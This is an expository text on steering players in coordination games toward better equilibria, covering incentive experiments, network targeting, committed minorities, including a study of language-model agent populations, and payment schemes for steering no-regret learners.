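Sometimes a steerer should leave the noise in place. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 0.2 and 1.2 if both choose A, 1.1 and 0.1 if both choose B, 1 each if the first chooses A and the second chooses B, and nothing if the first chooses B and the second chooses A. The better equilibrium has a total payoff of 1.4. If the second player chooses at random, the first still prefers A, and the average total is 1.7. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* proves that such an improvement is always possible in two-by-two coordination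 games where neither equilibrium without randomising has the highest total payoff. The gain disappears if the steerer removes the noise, so the intervention has to be permanent.

### Do the gains last?

The theory predicts that a temporary incentive works if it gets players past the original threshold. But in the experiment by van Huyck and colleagues, most students returned to the lowest effort soon after the cost of effort came back. *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2006) found that gains could last.

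In their experiment, four students acted as employees of a firm and each chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. They saw one another's choices after every round, without names. With a bonus rate of B, each earned, in an experimental currency,

200 − 5 × (own hours) + B × (fewest hours chosen in the firm).

The experimenters set the bonus at 6 for the first ten rounds to trap firms at zero hours. In most firms they then raised it to 8, 10 or 14 for at least ten rounds. Players knew the bonus for the current ten rounds but not for later ones.

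Zero hours remained an equilibrium at every bonus. If the other three employees each decide independently whether to move from 0 to 10 hours, the last column of the table shows how likely each must be to move for the fourth to break even by moving too.

| Bonus | Pay if all choose 0 | Pay if all choose 40 | Chance needed for each colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 240 | 94% |
| 8 | 200 | 320 | 85% |
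| 10 | 200 | 400 | 79% |
| 14 | 200 | 560 | 71% |

(The paper gives 76% for a bonus of 14, but that is the figure for a bonus of 11.)

The 2004 working paper reports that 45 of 58 firms had at least one employee who chose zero hours in round 10. Of these, 38 then got a higher bonus. By round 20, all four employees were choosing 40 hours in 15 of the 38 firms, while 11 firms still had someone choosing zero. Firms whose bonus stayed at 6 showed no lasting improvement.

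Larger increases did no better than smaller ones. Among the trapped firms, 8 of the 14 with a bonus of 8 or 10 reached full effort, compared with 7 of the 24 with a bonus of 14. If employees responded only to the threshold, the largest bonus should have worked best. Brandts and Cooper argue that the increase mattered mainly as a signal to everyone that it was time to try again. They fitted several models of noisy choice and learning to the data, and none reproduced the strong response to a higher bonus.

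Firms also seem to have recovered better when more employees responded early. Brandts (2009), in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations*, counts how many employees in each trapped firm raised their effort by at least 20 hours as soon as the bonus rose. The lowest effort in round 20 averaged about 16 hours in firms with one such employee and 30 in firms with four. The relationship just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

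A signal without money may be too weak to get groups out of the trap. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, used the payoffs from the game with a bonus of 6 and let one player either suggest an effort level or choose first. Neither kind of leadership worked in the long run, mainly because some players didn't follow.

In ten firms, the bonus rose temporarily from 6 to 14 and then returned to 6. Four of them kept everything they had gained. Eight firms had a lowest effort above zero when the bonus fell, and two of these stayed at 40 hours throughout. In the other six, at least one employee cut back immediately. Two of those six recovered because the other employees kept their effort steady and those who had cut back returned to their earlier level. In the remaining four, colleagues responded by cutting their effort too, and the firm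 settled at a lower level.

### Why the results differ

Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007) found less hopeful results in *Solving coordination failure with “all-or-none” group-level incentives*. They let groups settle at the inefficient equilibrium of a similar lowest-effort game, then introduced temporary flat rewards or penalties. The incentives varied in size, and some applied only to the efficient equilibrium while others covered several outcomes. All of them improved coordination while they lasted, but groups tended to return to the inefficient outcome afterwards.

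The two results are more similar than they sound. In Brandts and Cooper's experiment, six of the ten firms that returned to the original bonus either never escaped the trap or lost some of their gains. With so few firms, the difference between "often lasts" and "usually fades" could be partly due to chance.

The kind of incentive may also affect whether players keep up their effort after it is reduced or removed. Brandts and Cooper's bonus rewarded every increase in the group's lowest effort, and a smaller bonus remained after the cut. An all-or-none reward pays for reaching a particular result and then ends, so players may see the money as the reason for their effort and expect others to stop when it ends.

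Group size and limited information help explain why van Huyck and colleagues saw such a complete relapse. Each student played with 13 to 15 others instead of three, and saw only the group's lowest effort. When it fell, a student couldn't tell whether one person had cut back or everyone had. In related work, Brandts and Cooper found that showing employees only the lowest effort made recoveries after a bonus increase substantially less likely.

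Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011), in *Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings*, tested whether gains last longer when players have another reason to maintain them. Players in groups of six chose whether to pay 32 for protection. Buying it was the better choice, on average, if at least four of the other five also did. In one version, players risked losing 100, and the risk fell as more of them bought protection. In the other, they lost the average amount from that risk for certain. The experimenters subsidised two players in some groups for 20 rounds, then removed the subsidy for another 20.

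| Version | Buying protection with the subsidy | After its removal | Groups that started without a subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random losses | 79% | 79% | 71% |
| Certain losses | 74% | 68% | 64% |

The gain lasted when losses were random and mostly faded when they were certain. In a survey after the game, 43% of players facing certain losses said the lower cost was the only reason to buy protection, compared with 22% of those facing random losses. Most players in the random version saw protection as the safer option, a reason to buy it that remained after the subsidy ended. Because players answered after playing, they may have been explaining what they had already seen happen. If Gong and colleagues are right, a temporary subsidy is more promising for fire protection or computer security than for a stag hunt, where the target is the riskier action.

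A steerer that isn't sure the gains will last can cut the incentive in stages. In nine of Brandts and Cooper's firms, the bonus fell from 14 to 10 instead of to 6, and the average lowest effort went up. Acting early may also help. When firms had spent twenty rounds at the low bonus instead of ten, employees who raised their effort after an increase to 14 were more likely to give up when others didn't follow, although the effect on the firms' results was small.

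## Steering through a few of the players

Even a temporary incentive usually goes to every player. When players copy the people around them, a steerer can try to steer a few of them and let the rest follow. Those few may be players it pays or agents it has placed in the population. The steerer may also be one of the players.

### Choosing two hunters out of seven

Suppose each hunter hunts only with their neighbours in a network and takes whichever action does better on average against them. Stag spreads poorly in the usual stag hunt because the threshold is 3/4, so a hunter with three or fewer neighbours switches to Stag only after all of them have. Suppose instead that the deer is larger, and a joint hunt pays 7 rather than 4. The threshold then falls to 3/7, and a hunter switches once half of their neighbours hunt Stag.

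Seven hunters, A to G, all start by hunting Hare. A, B, C and D each hunt with the other three. D also hunts with E, E with F, and F with G. The steerer can pay two of the seven enough that they hunt Stag whatever the others do.

Paying D and G leaves only four players hunting stag, even though D has the most neighbours and G is at the far end of the chain. E and F follow because each now has a stag hunter on one side. A, B and C don't, because each sees only one stag hunter among three neighbours.

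If the steerer pays A instead of D, everyone switches. F follows G, and E follows F. D then sees two stag hunters, A and E, among its four neighbours and switches too. B and C now each see two stag hunters among their three neighbours, so they follow.

A, B and C shield one another from outside influence, so the steerer has to pay at least one of them. Paying two players converts everyone for 15 of the 21 possible pairs, and the other six pairs fail because they include none of the three.

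### Whom to pay first

The two successful payments above cost 3 each, because neither A nor G has a stag-hunting neighbour at the start. The steerer can do better by paying in sequence. Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2019), in *Incentive-Based Control of Asynchronous Best-Response Dynamics on Binary Decision Networks*, developed a method for this. It uses the smallest reward that makes a player switch, which in this game is anything above

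r = 3 − 7 × (share of neighbours hunting Stag).

For each remaining hare hunter, the steerer calculates this reward and simulates who would follow. It then pays the player who brings the largest gain relative to the reward, waits for the spread to stop, and repeats the calculation.

| First player paid | Reward | Stag hunters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 4 |
| E, F or G | 3 | 3 |

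The method picks D first, with a reward of 3. A then has one stag hunter among its three neighbours, so a reward of 0.67 is enough to make it switch, and B and C follow without a reward. The total is 3.67 per round until everyone has switched, compared with 21 for a flat reward of 3 to all seven players. As in divide and conquer, later players need smaller rewards, but here most need none. No other choice is cheaper in this network, because the first player always needs 3, rewarding one player is never enough to switch everyone, and the second needs at least 0.67.

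In a coordination game, if the players are at an equilibrium when the steerer offers rewards for Stag, nobody ever switches away from Stag, and the final outcome doesn't depend on the order in which players revise. The steerer can therefore rely on a simulation of just one order. To see why the order doesn't matter, suppose some players switch to Stag under one order but never under another, and consider the first of them to switch. Everyone who switched before that player also switches eventually under the other order. The player then has at least as much reason to switch and will do so at the next opportunity, which contradicts the assumption.

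Riehl and his co-authors measure the gain with a potential function, in which each new stag hunter counts for one less than their number of neighbours. Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022), in *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations*, count the new stag hunters instead, which works nearly as well and also covers populations where some players give best replies and others imitate. With either measure, the computing time grows at most with the cube of the number of players. Finding the exact cheapest set seems to be much harder, so Cao (2023), in *Control of networked coordination games*, recommends the step-by-step method. Durand, Como and Fagnani use a randomised search for a related problem, finding the smallest set of players who would convert everyone if forced to switch. In the seven-hunter network, that set has two players.

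If players imitate their highest-earning neighbour, paying a hare hunter to switch doesn't help, because imitators look at what others earn. The steerer has to pay someone who already hunts Stag, so that they out-earn the hare hunters nearby. If everyone hunts Hare, no reward works, because there is no stag hunter to imitate.

Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017), in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, tested several ways of choosing whom to pay on 500 simulated networks of 20 imitators. Their method needed an average reward of 0.064, close to the minimum possible of 0.063. Paying the best-connected players first needed 0.066, and paying players at random needed 0.086. Knowing only which players have the most neighbours is therefore enough to get most of the benefit of targeting, at least in networks like these. As these networks grew, targeting saved less compared with a uniform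 reward, but among players who give best replies, it saved more as networks grew.

All these methods require the steerer to know how the players behave, a limitation that Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*.

### Committed minorities

A steerer who doesn't know the network can instead place players in the population who are committed to taking the target action whatever the others do. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many such players are needed.

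The Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes 10 groups of 20 people who earned money by agreeing on a linguistic norm. Everyone in a group could meet everyone else. Once a group had settled on a norm, confederates of the experimenters began to push a different one. The share of confederates varied between groups, and minorities that reached the tipping point of about 25% consistently overturned the established norm. In a summary of the study, *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, the researchers contrast this with the 51% that standard stability analysis would require.

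A quarter can be enough because people react to the few partners they have met recently. Suppose each ordinary player remembers the last three names they heard and uses the more common one. If a share p of the population uses the new name, most of a player's last three partners used it with probability 3p² − 2p³. With a committed share c, the new name's share settles where

p = c + (1 − c)(3p² − 2p³).

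At c = 10%, use of the new name stalls at 17%, but above c = 1/9, or about 11%, it rises to 100%. When players have longer memories, a chance run of the new name is less likely to sway them, so the steerer needs more committed players.

| Names remembered | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 11 | 24% |
| All | 50% |

Payoffs matter at least as much as memory. In the naming game, the two names are equally good, and the committed share needed is 11% when players remember three partners. In the stag hunt, a player with the same memory switches to Stag only if all three partners hunted Stag, which raises the share needed to 67%. A single hare hunter among the three is enough to make a player switch to Hare, so any share of committed hare hunters, however small, would eventually turn a large population of stag hunters to Hare. The 25% figure is therefore a poor guide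 for a steerer whose target is the riskier action.

Estimates of the critical share from outside the laboratory vary even more. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) cites studies that put it at 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and others in which 0.3% of a population was enough to trigger linguistic and social change. In such cases it is hard to separate the minority's influence from everything else that was changing.

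Ashery and colleagues also ran the naming game with groups of 24 or more language-model agents. The agents settled on shared names without central direction, and a large enough committed minority could overturn those names. The critical size depended on the model and on which name the group had adopted. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned an agreed name for one the model favoured more strongly, even with no committed agents. A steerer may therefore need no committed agents to move a group to the favoured name, but has to overcome the model's bias to move it to another.

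Critics objected that the models might be repeating what they had read about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that agents bound to settle on a predetermined name would have ignored the committed minority. The agents didn't ignore it, which is good evidence that they respond to their partners. It doesn't show where they learned to do so, but a steerer doesn't need to know that.

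### When people differ

A population may keep a norm even when most people would gain from abandoning it. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) let players' preferences shift gradually away from an established norm. Each player had to weigh the benefit of abandoning the norm against the penalty for differing from the others. In 96% of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon a harmful norm. Many groups kept the norm even when they could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups abandoned it when they were helped to reach a common understanding of the benefits of change, which suggests that a steerer can sometimes inform everyone instead of converting a few.

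In *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) argued that ordinary differences between people can stop a change from spreading. Their main example was female genital cutting, where people who run programmes against the practice often hope that families who give it up will influence the rest.

Suppose 100 people can all see one another's choices, and each will change once more than 40% of the group has. Converting any 41 of them is enough to change the rest. Now suppose that half will change once more than 10% of the group has, and the other half only once more than 70% has. The average threshold is still 40%, but the result depends on which people the programme converts.

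| Whom the programme converts | Number needed to change everyone |
|---|---|
| The resistant half first | 21 |
| A representative sample | 42 |
| The willing half first | 71 |

If a programme converts 41 willing people, the change reaches 50 people and stops. The programme has paid for people who would have changed anyway, as the steerer did by paying D and G in the network. Efferson and his co-authors recommend targeting a representative sample rather than volunteers who already lean towards change. Targeting the resistant half looks even better in this table, but those people are harder to identify and probably cost more to convince. It may also be best to convert 11 willing people first, see how far the change spreads, and then spend the rest of the money on people who haven't changed.

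### Players who give to one another

Players can also try to steer one another without an outsider adding incentives. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021), learning agents can give away some of their own reward. In the paper's stag hunt, hunting together gives a reward of 2, foraging always gives 1, and hunting alone gives −2, −6 or −10. At each turn, an agent chooses whether to hunt or forage and whether to give the other agent 10.

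An agent always does worse by giving than by taking the same action without giving, so no agent gives in equilibrium. The original equilibria therefore remain, and gifts can affect only which one the agents reach. Wang and colleagues trained agents with deep Q-networks, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and counted how often the agents learned to hunt together in 1,024 runs.

| Game | Threshold for hunting | Without gifts | With gifts |
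|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting alone costs 2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Hunting alone costs 6 | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Hunting alone costs 10 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three agents, cost 6 | 87.5% | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four agents, cost 6 | 87.5% | 5.1% | 7.4% |

Gifts helped when hunting was risky but hurt slightly when it was less risky, perhaps because two extra actions made learning harder. Even with gifts, about four in five pairs ended up foraging.

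Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the risk of hunting. But an agent receives the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift adds the same amount to both and leaves the threshold unchanged. In the mathematical model that accompanies the experiments, where agents follow the exact gradient of their expected reward, the benefit must come from how gifting affects the giver's learning. Giving lowers the giver's reward, so agents learn to stop. As they do, hunting without giving and foraging without giving both get a boost, and the one that is already more likely gets the larger boost. This can move agents who lean towards hunting past a boundary they would not otherwise have crossed. A gift that depended on the recipient hunting would lower the threshold directly, as the steerer's promises to stag hunters do.

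### Steering by playing

A player who knows how another player learns can steer it without giving anything away. Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, worked out when this is possible. A follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) learner keeps a running total y of what each action would have earned. It then plays the mixed strategy x that maximises

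x·y − h(x),

where h is a penalty that keeps x from jumping straight to one action. Multiplicative weights is the best-known example.

Suppose the learner has n actions, and let A be the table of its payoffs, with one column for each of the steerer's actions. The steerer can move the learner from any mixed strategy to any other, as long as both give every action some probability, exactly when two conditions hold:

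1. The steerer has a mixed strategy that uses all of its own actions and makes all the learner's actions equally good.
2. After subtracting each column's average from that column, A has rank n − 1.

Together, these conditions let the steerer push the differences between the learner's totals in every direction. If the first condition fails, some weighted combination of those totals can never fall, so the steerer can't reach strategies that would require it to fall. If the second fails, the steerer can't push at all in some directions.

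The stag hunt meets both conditions. The learner is indifferent when the steerer hunts Stag three quarters of the time. Subtracting each column's average from the learner's payoffs leaves columns of (0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), which have rank 1, as required with two actions. Every two-player coordination game with two actions each also meets both conditions, because the learner strictly prefers to match whichever action the steerer takes, and some mixture of the steerer's actions leaves it indifferent.

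To bring the learner to Stag, the steerer keeps playing Stag. A learner that uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1 and starts at 5% Stag reaches 95% after 59 rounds. Until the learner plays Stag three quarters of the time, the steerer earns less than the 3 it could get from Hare. The steerer gives up about 69 over the first 41 rounds and needs about 120 rounds to earn that back. Steering by playing therefore also requires giving up payoff early on, which only a patient player will accept.

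The steerer may also be selfish. In the battle of the sexes, a player who always goes to the concert can teach the other to come along, and then gets 4 each time while the learner gets 2.

With more actions, controllability can fail. Zhang, Du and Dong change one payoff in rock-paper-scissors so that the only mixture that makes the learner indifferent leaves out one of the steerer's actions, and some of the learner's strategies become unreachable. But a steerer who only wants to reach an equilibrium may not need full control. For example, suppose the learner in the stag hunt can also stay at home for a payoff of 1. Hare always beats staying at home, so the first condition fails, but a steerer who keeps playing Stag still brings the learner to Stag.

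Additional learners are a more serious obstacle. For games with more than one learner, the paper gives only sufficient conditions. One requires the steerer to have a strategy that makes every learner indifferent between actions, whatever the other learners do. In a stag hunt with one steerer and two learners who meet at random, no such strategy exists. If both learners hunt Stag less than half the time, each gets less than 3 from Stag even when the steerer always hunts it. Both then drift to Hare, and the steerer cannot stop them through its play in the game.

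## Steering no-regret learners with payments that shrink to zero

A steerer who can pay can get around this obstacle by insuring lone stag hunters, which works for any number of learners. But learners take time to find out that Stag is now the better action, and until they do, some of them claim the insurance. *Steering No-Regret Learners to Optimal Equilibria* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023), since revised and retitled, works out how much the steerer pays and how long steering takes when the steerer knows almost nothing about how the players learn.

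### The steering problem

The steerer knows the game and an upper bound R(T) on each player's total regret after T rounds. This bound must grow more slowly than T, and for typical learning algorithms it grows like √T. In every round, the steerer announces what it will pay each player in each possible outcome. Each payment must be between 0 and a cap P. The players then choose their actions, and their regret is measured using payoffs that include the payments.

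The steerer succeeds if two quantities go to zero as T grows. One is the average realised payment to each player per round. The other is the distance from the target, which is the sum over all outcomes of

|share of rounds with this outcome − its share in the target equilibrium|.

If the target is a single outcome, this distance is twice the share of rounds in which the players reached a different outcome. A distance of 0.1 therefore means the players reached the target in 95% of rounds.

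### Why a fixed budget fails

Dividing the stag hunt's payoffs by 4 gives each player 1 for a joint hunt, 0.75 for Hare and 0 for hunting Stag alone. In this example, the steerer can spend 100 in total, however long the game lasts, and the players' regret may grow as 2√T.

For the first 10,000 rounds, the hunters play any equilibrium of the game with payments, so they have no regret. After that, they both hunt Hare whenever this is an equilibrium given the current promises. It is one unless the steerer promises a hunter more than 0.75 for hunting Stag alone. In that case, that hunter hunts Stag while the other hunts Hare, and the steerer has to pay.

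The steerer can afford this at most 133 times. Each time adds at most 1 to a hunter's regret (measured relative to the range of payoffs including payments), so the total never exceeds 133. The no-regret limit is already 200 after 10,000 rounds. These hunters therefore meet the no-regret standard, yet after round 10,000 they hunt Hare together in all but at most 133 rounds. A larger budget M only delays this, since the hunters then switch to the stubborn rule after M² rounds.

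Zhang and colleagues prove this with a slightly different coordination game. Few real players would behave like these hunters, but a steerer who knows only the regret limit can't rule that behavior out, so it has to let its total spending grow without bound while the average per round shrinks. A later paper, *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), also allows total spending to grow in this way.

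### The payment rule for one-shot games

In a game where everyone moves once, at the same time, the rule has two parts. A player who takes the target action gets a small bonus α, plus 1 if anybody else has deviated. A player who takes any other action gets nothing. In the rescaled stag hunt, a player's payoffs become:

| | Other hunts Stag | Other hunts Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt Stag | 1 + α | 1 + α |
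| Hunt Hare | 0.75 | 0.75 |

This is a zero-cost promise with a small bonus added to rule out ties.

The proof that the rule works has four steps, for n players and payoffs between 0 and 1.

1. The target action is better by at least α, whatever the others do. If they all follow the target, it is already a best reply, and the bonus adds α. If someone deviates, the extra payment of 1 covers the largest possible loss.
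2. Each deviation therefore adds at least α to the deviating player's regret. Including payments, that regret is at most 4R(T), so each player deviates in at most 4R(T)/(αT) of the rounds on average.
3. Write ε for 4nR(T)/T. Adding up the players, someone deviates in at most ε/α of the rounds, so the distance from the target is at most 2ε/α.
4. Each player gets at most α in every round, plus 1 in rounds when somebody else deviates. The average payment is therefore at most α + ε/α.

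A larger bonus makes deviations rarer, but the steerer has to pay it in every round. If ε is 0.0025, the limits are:

| Bonus α | Average payment at most | Distance at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Setting α = √ε minimizes the upper bound on payments, and both bounds then equal 2√ε. When regret is √T, the bounds shrink like T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

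### How many rounds this takes

For the two stag hunters with R(T) = √T, ε is 8/√T.

| Limit on payment and distance | Rounds needed | Total payment per player at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| 0.2 | 640,000 | 128,000 |
| 0.1 | 10.24 million | 1.02 million |
| 0.05 | 164 million | 8.2 million |

Two programs that play a thousand rounds a second need just under three hours to reach a limit of 0.1, while two people who play once a week need almost 200,000 years.

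These are worst-case figures, and the stag hunt is easier. The proof uses only the margin α, but with these payments Stag beats Hare by 0.25 + α. Even without the bonus, the margin of 0.25 guarantees a distance of 0.1 after about 102,000 rounds, and the average payment is then at most 0.025.

Actual learners can be much faster still. Suppose both hunters use multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1 on the original payoffs, and both start at 5% Stag. If the steerer promises 4, in the original units, to a lone stag hunter, each hunter reaches 95% Stag after 59 rounds. The average distance falls below 0.1 after about 800 rounds. The steerer pays each hunter about 38 in total, however long the game continues.

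A fixed budget is therefore enough for these two learners. The impossibility result applies when the steerer knows only a bound on the learners' regret. Which learning rules allow a fixed budget is still an open question.

The rule also depends on a roughly correct limit on the players' regret. Suppose the steerer chooses α for 10.24 million rounds, but the players' regret is ten times what it assumed. The limit on the distance then rises from 0.1 to 1, and the limit on the average payment from 0.1 to 0.55. Overestimating regret is safer, but it makes the steerer pay a larger bonus than necessary.

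The guarantee covers only targets that are equilibria. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) shows that in some games a steerer can't reach its chosen outcome with average payments that shrink to zero, even if it also controls what players know. If the target equilibrium requires players to randomise, the steerer may also have to recommend actions.

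### When the steerer sees whole strategies

In a game with several moves, a strategy is a plan for every situation a player might face, including those that never arise. The steerer can sometimes see these plans, for instance when the players are programs whose code it can read.

Let x_i be player i's plan, x_−i the others' plans, and d the target plans. The steerer pays player i the sum of three terms:

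1. A bonus proportional to α for following the target plan.
2. The difference u_i(x_i, d_−i) − u_i(x_i, x_−i), which compensates the player for the others' deviations.
3. An amount that the player can't influence, just large enough to keep the total from being negative.

The second term adjusts each player's payoff to what it would have been if everyone else had followed the target. A hunter who plays Stag while the other plays Hare gets the missing 1, as before. The third term matters when a player gains from another player's deviation. If that gain is 0.3, the steerer would have to charge the player 0.3 under the second term alone, which isn't allowed.

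Since the target is an equilibrium, following it is now a best reply to anything the others do, and the bonus makes it strictly better. The rest of the proof is similar to the one for one-shot games. No payment has to exceed 3, and the average payment and the distance are each at most 3|Z|√ε, where |Z| is the number of ways the game can end.

The limits again shrink like T^(−1/4), but the factor |Z| greatly increases the number of rounds needed. With two players and ten possible endings, a limit of 0.1 requires about 500 billion rounds. Zhang and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants, so the true requirement is probably much lower.

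### When the steerer sees only the path of play

More often, the steerer sees only what the players actually did, so it can base payments only on how the game ended. In one-shot games this makes no difference. In longer games, a fixed cap on payments can make steering impossible, even if the players have zero regret.

The proof uses a stag hunt with n players. Chance first picks one of n + 1 equally likely cases. In n of them, a single player chooses alone and gets 1/2 for Hare or 0 for Stag. In the remaining case, the players choose one after another, starting with a random player. If anyone chooses Hare, the game ends at once and all get 0. If everyone chooses Stag, all get 1. When choosing, no player knows which case has occurred.

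Everyone hunting Stag is an equilibrium that gives each player 1/(n + 1) on average. Everyone hunting Hare is also an equilibrium, but it gives each player half as much.

Suppose there are 100 players and they all hunt Hare. To make one of them switch, the steerer must add more than (1/2)/101 to that player's average payoff from Stag. It has only two opportunities:

- It can pay the player for choosing Stag alone. But the player will keep collecting this payment after everyone has switched to Stag, so the average payment won't go to zero.
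- It can pay when the player is first in line, chooses Stag, and the next player chooses Hare. This payment stops once everyone hunts Stag. But the player is first in line in only one round out of 10,100, so the payment must be above 50, when the most anyone can earn from the game is 1.

If the cap is 25, the second kind of payment provides at most half the incentive, and the steerer has to provide the rest through payments that never end. The same problem arises under any cap if there are enough players.

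A steerer who could see players' whole plans would know that the others intended to hunt Hare even in rounds where only one player chose. It could compensate that player in those rounds and stop once the others changed their plans. If it can't see their plans, it rarely sees another player let a stag hunter down, so it has to make each compensation very large.

### Payments that grow

Zhang and colleagues solve this by letting the cap rise with the planned number of rounds. If everyone's moves are consistent with the target, each player gets a small bonus α. If anyone deviates, the deviators get nothing and every other player gets a large payment P.

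Two players seldom deviate from the target in the same round, because either could have collected the large payment P by following it. A player who considers deviating therefore faces others who nearly always follow the target. Against such players, following it is already a best reply, and the bonus makes it strictly better than deviating. The proof can't rely on making the target dominant, because in some games the steerer would then have to keep paying after everyone has reached it.

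With ε now standing for R(T)/T, the proof limits the total rate of deviation to

2Pε / (α − 4|Z|/P).

This limit requires α to be larger than 4|Z|/P. With a fixed P, the steerer would have to keep paying a bonus of at least that size forever, so it has to increase P over time for the bonus to shrink.

When regret grows like √T, the paper's choice makes the large payment P grow like T^(1/8), so it doubles only when the number of rounds rises 256-fold, and makes α shrink like T^(−1/8). The frequency of deviations falls like T^(−1/4), faster than P grows, so average payments shrink like T^(−1/8).

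But the starting values are extreme. In the three-player version of the hunt, which can end in 18 ways, the steerer would have to promise 2,880 to anyone let down by another player to guarantee an average payment of at most 0.1. The game would also need about 1.8 × 10²⁰ rounds, which would take more than five billion years at a thousand rounds per second. The theorem shows that steering is possible in principle when the steerer sees only the path of play, but it gives little indication of how long a real steerer would need.

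Following the target isn't a dominant strategy under this rule, so some players may move further away from it before they approach it. A steerer who judges progress from the first few rounds could give up on a scheme that is working.

### Finding the best equilibrium while steering

So far, the steerer has known which equilibrium it wants. It could find the best one in advance, but in a large game that takes much more computation than one step of a learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the steerer run a learning algorithm of its own.

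In each round, this algorithm chooses a rule for recommending actions, and the steerer pays players under the rule for whole strategies, with "follow the recommendation" as the target. The algorithm then receives a score:

(value of the recommended outcome to the steerer)/λ − (players' total gain from disobeying).

A player's gain from disobeying is how much more their current strategy would earn than obeying would, if everyone else obeyed. A large λ makes the algorithm put more weight on obedience than on the steerer's own goal. If λ is large enough, the best recommendation rule against players who look for profitable ways to disobey is exactly the steerer's best equilibrium.

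In the example of the two users choosing between a fast and a slow service provider, the providers are worth 6 and 4 to a user alone and half as much to each if they share. Suppose the steerer owns the slow provider and wants as many users as possible. Its algorithm might begin by recommending the slow provider to both. Each user would gain 4 by switching alone to the fast one, so they learn to disobey and the score falls.

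The best rule the owner can sustain recommends the slow provider to both users one time in nine and otherwise splits them at random. A user who hears "slow" has a four in five chance of being alone there. Either provider would give that user 3.6 on average, so the user has no reason to disobey. The slow provider gets 1.11 users on average, compared with 1 if the owner always split them.

The average payment, the players' disobedience and the steerer's shortfall from its best equilibrium all shrink at a rate of T^(−1/6). The steerer doesn't need to know every way players can disobey. If some users can't switch to the fast provider, the algorithm learns from their behaviour that it can recommend the slow one more often.

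| What the steerer sees | Target | Payments shrink like | Rounds needed to halve the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole strategies | Known | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Whole strategies | Found while steering | T^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| Path of play | Known | T^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |

In one-shot games, a version that observes only the players' actions also finds the best equilibrium at the T^(−1/6) rate. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible in games with several moves.

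### Experiments

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a more practical version of the rule for steerers who see only the path of play. They fixed the large payment at one, two, four or eight times the range of the game's payoffs, and adjusted the bonus according to the players' current distance from the target. The players used CFR+, a regret-minimising algorithm developed for poker. The steerer computed the best equilibrium beforehand and paid nothing in the first ten rounds.

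The experiments cover four games and seven types of equilibrium, which differ in what the steerer may recommend and how players can disobey. The table shows how long the plotted runs last when the steerer recommends each move as the player reaches it and makes the smallest promise.

| Game | What the players do | Rounds plotted |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Three players bet in a simplified poker game | 30 to 40 |
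| Sheriff | A smuggler may bribe a sheriff, who decides whether to inspect the cargo | 40 to 60 |
| Ridesharing | Two drivers race to pick up passengers on a small road map | 15 to 20 |
| Battleship | Two players hide ships on 2 × 2 grids and fire at each other | 60 to 80 |

The steerer moved the players towards the best outcome in every game and for every type of equilibrium. In most cases, the players reached the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds with a fixed promise, which is far better than the theorem guarantees.

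Some cases were much slower, such as another type of equilibrium in Kuhn poker, where the runs last more than 6,000 rounds. Larger promises generally worked faster but cost more. In the sheriff game, raising the promise eightfold raised the highest payments roughly sixfold, from about 50 to 300. One set of Battleship runs seems to be an exception on speed, since the plot covers about 10,000 rounds with a promise of four times the payoff range but only about 3,000 with the smallest promise.

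The results are encouraging, but they come from small games and a single learning algorithm. In ridesharing, the runs for two of the seven types of equilibrium ended within about four rounds, before the steerer started to pay, so they don't test the effect of payments. The experiments also didn't test the method that looks for the best equilibrium while steering.

### Players who hold out

Regret is calculated with the steerer's offers held fixed, so it excludes what a player might have gained by making the steerer change them. A player who looks ahead may therefore accept a lot of regret on purpose.

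Suppose the steerer wants the couple in the battle of the sexes to go to the match, but the first player insists on going to the concert. The second player is a no-regret learner. If the steerer promises slightly more than 4 for going to the match alone, the second player goes to the match and collects the payment every time. The first player gets 0 each round but would have got 2 by joining the second at the match, so their regret is at least 2 per round.

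Holding out is a mistake if the steerer keeps paying. But suppose the steerer gives up after 100 rounds, having spent more than 400. The second player then learns to come to the concert, and the first player gets 4 per round instead of 2. The first player recovers the loss from holding out after about another 100 rounds, plus the time the second player takes to switch. A steerer with a limited budget therefore has good reason to worry about a patient opponent.

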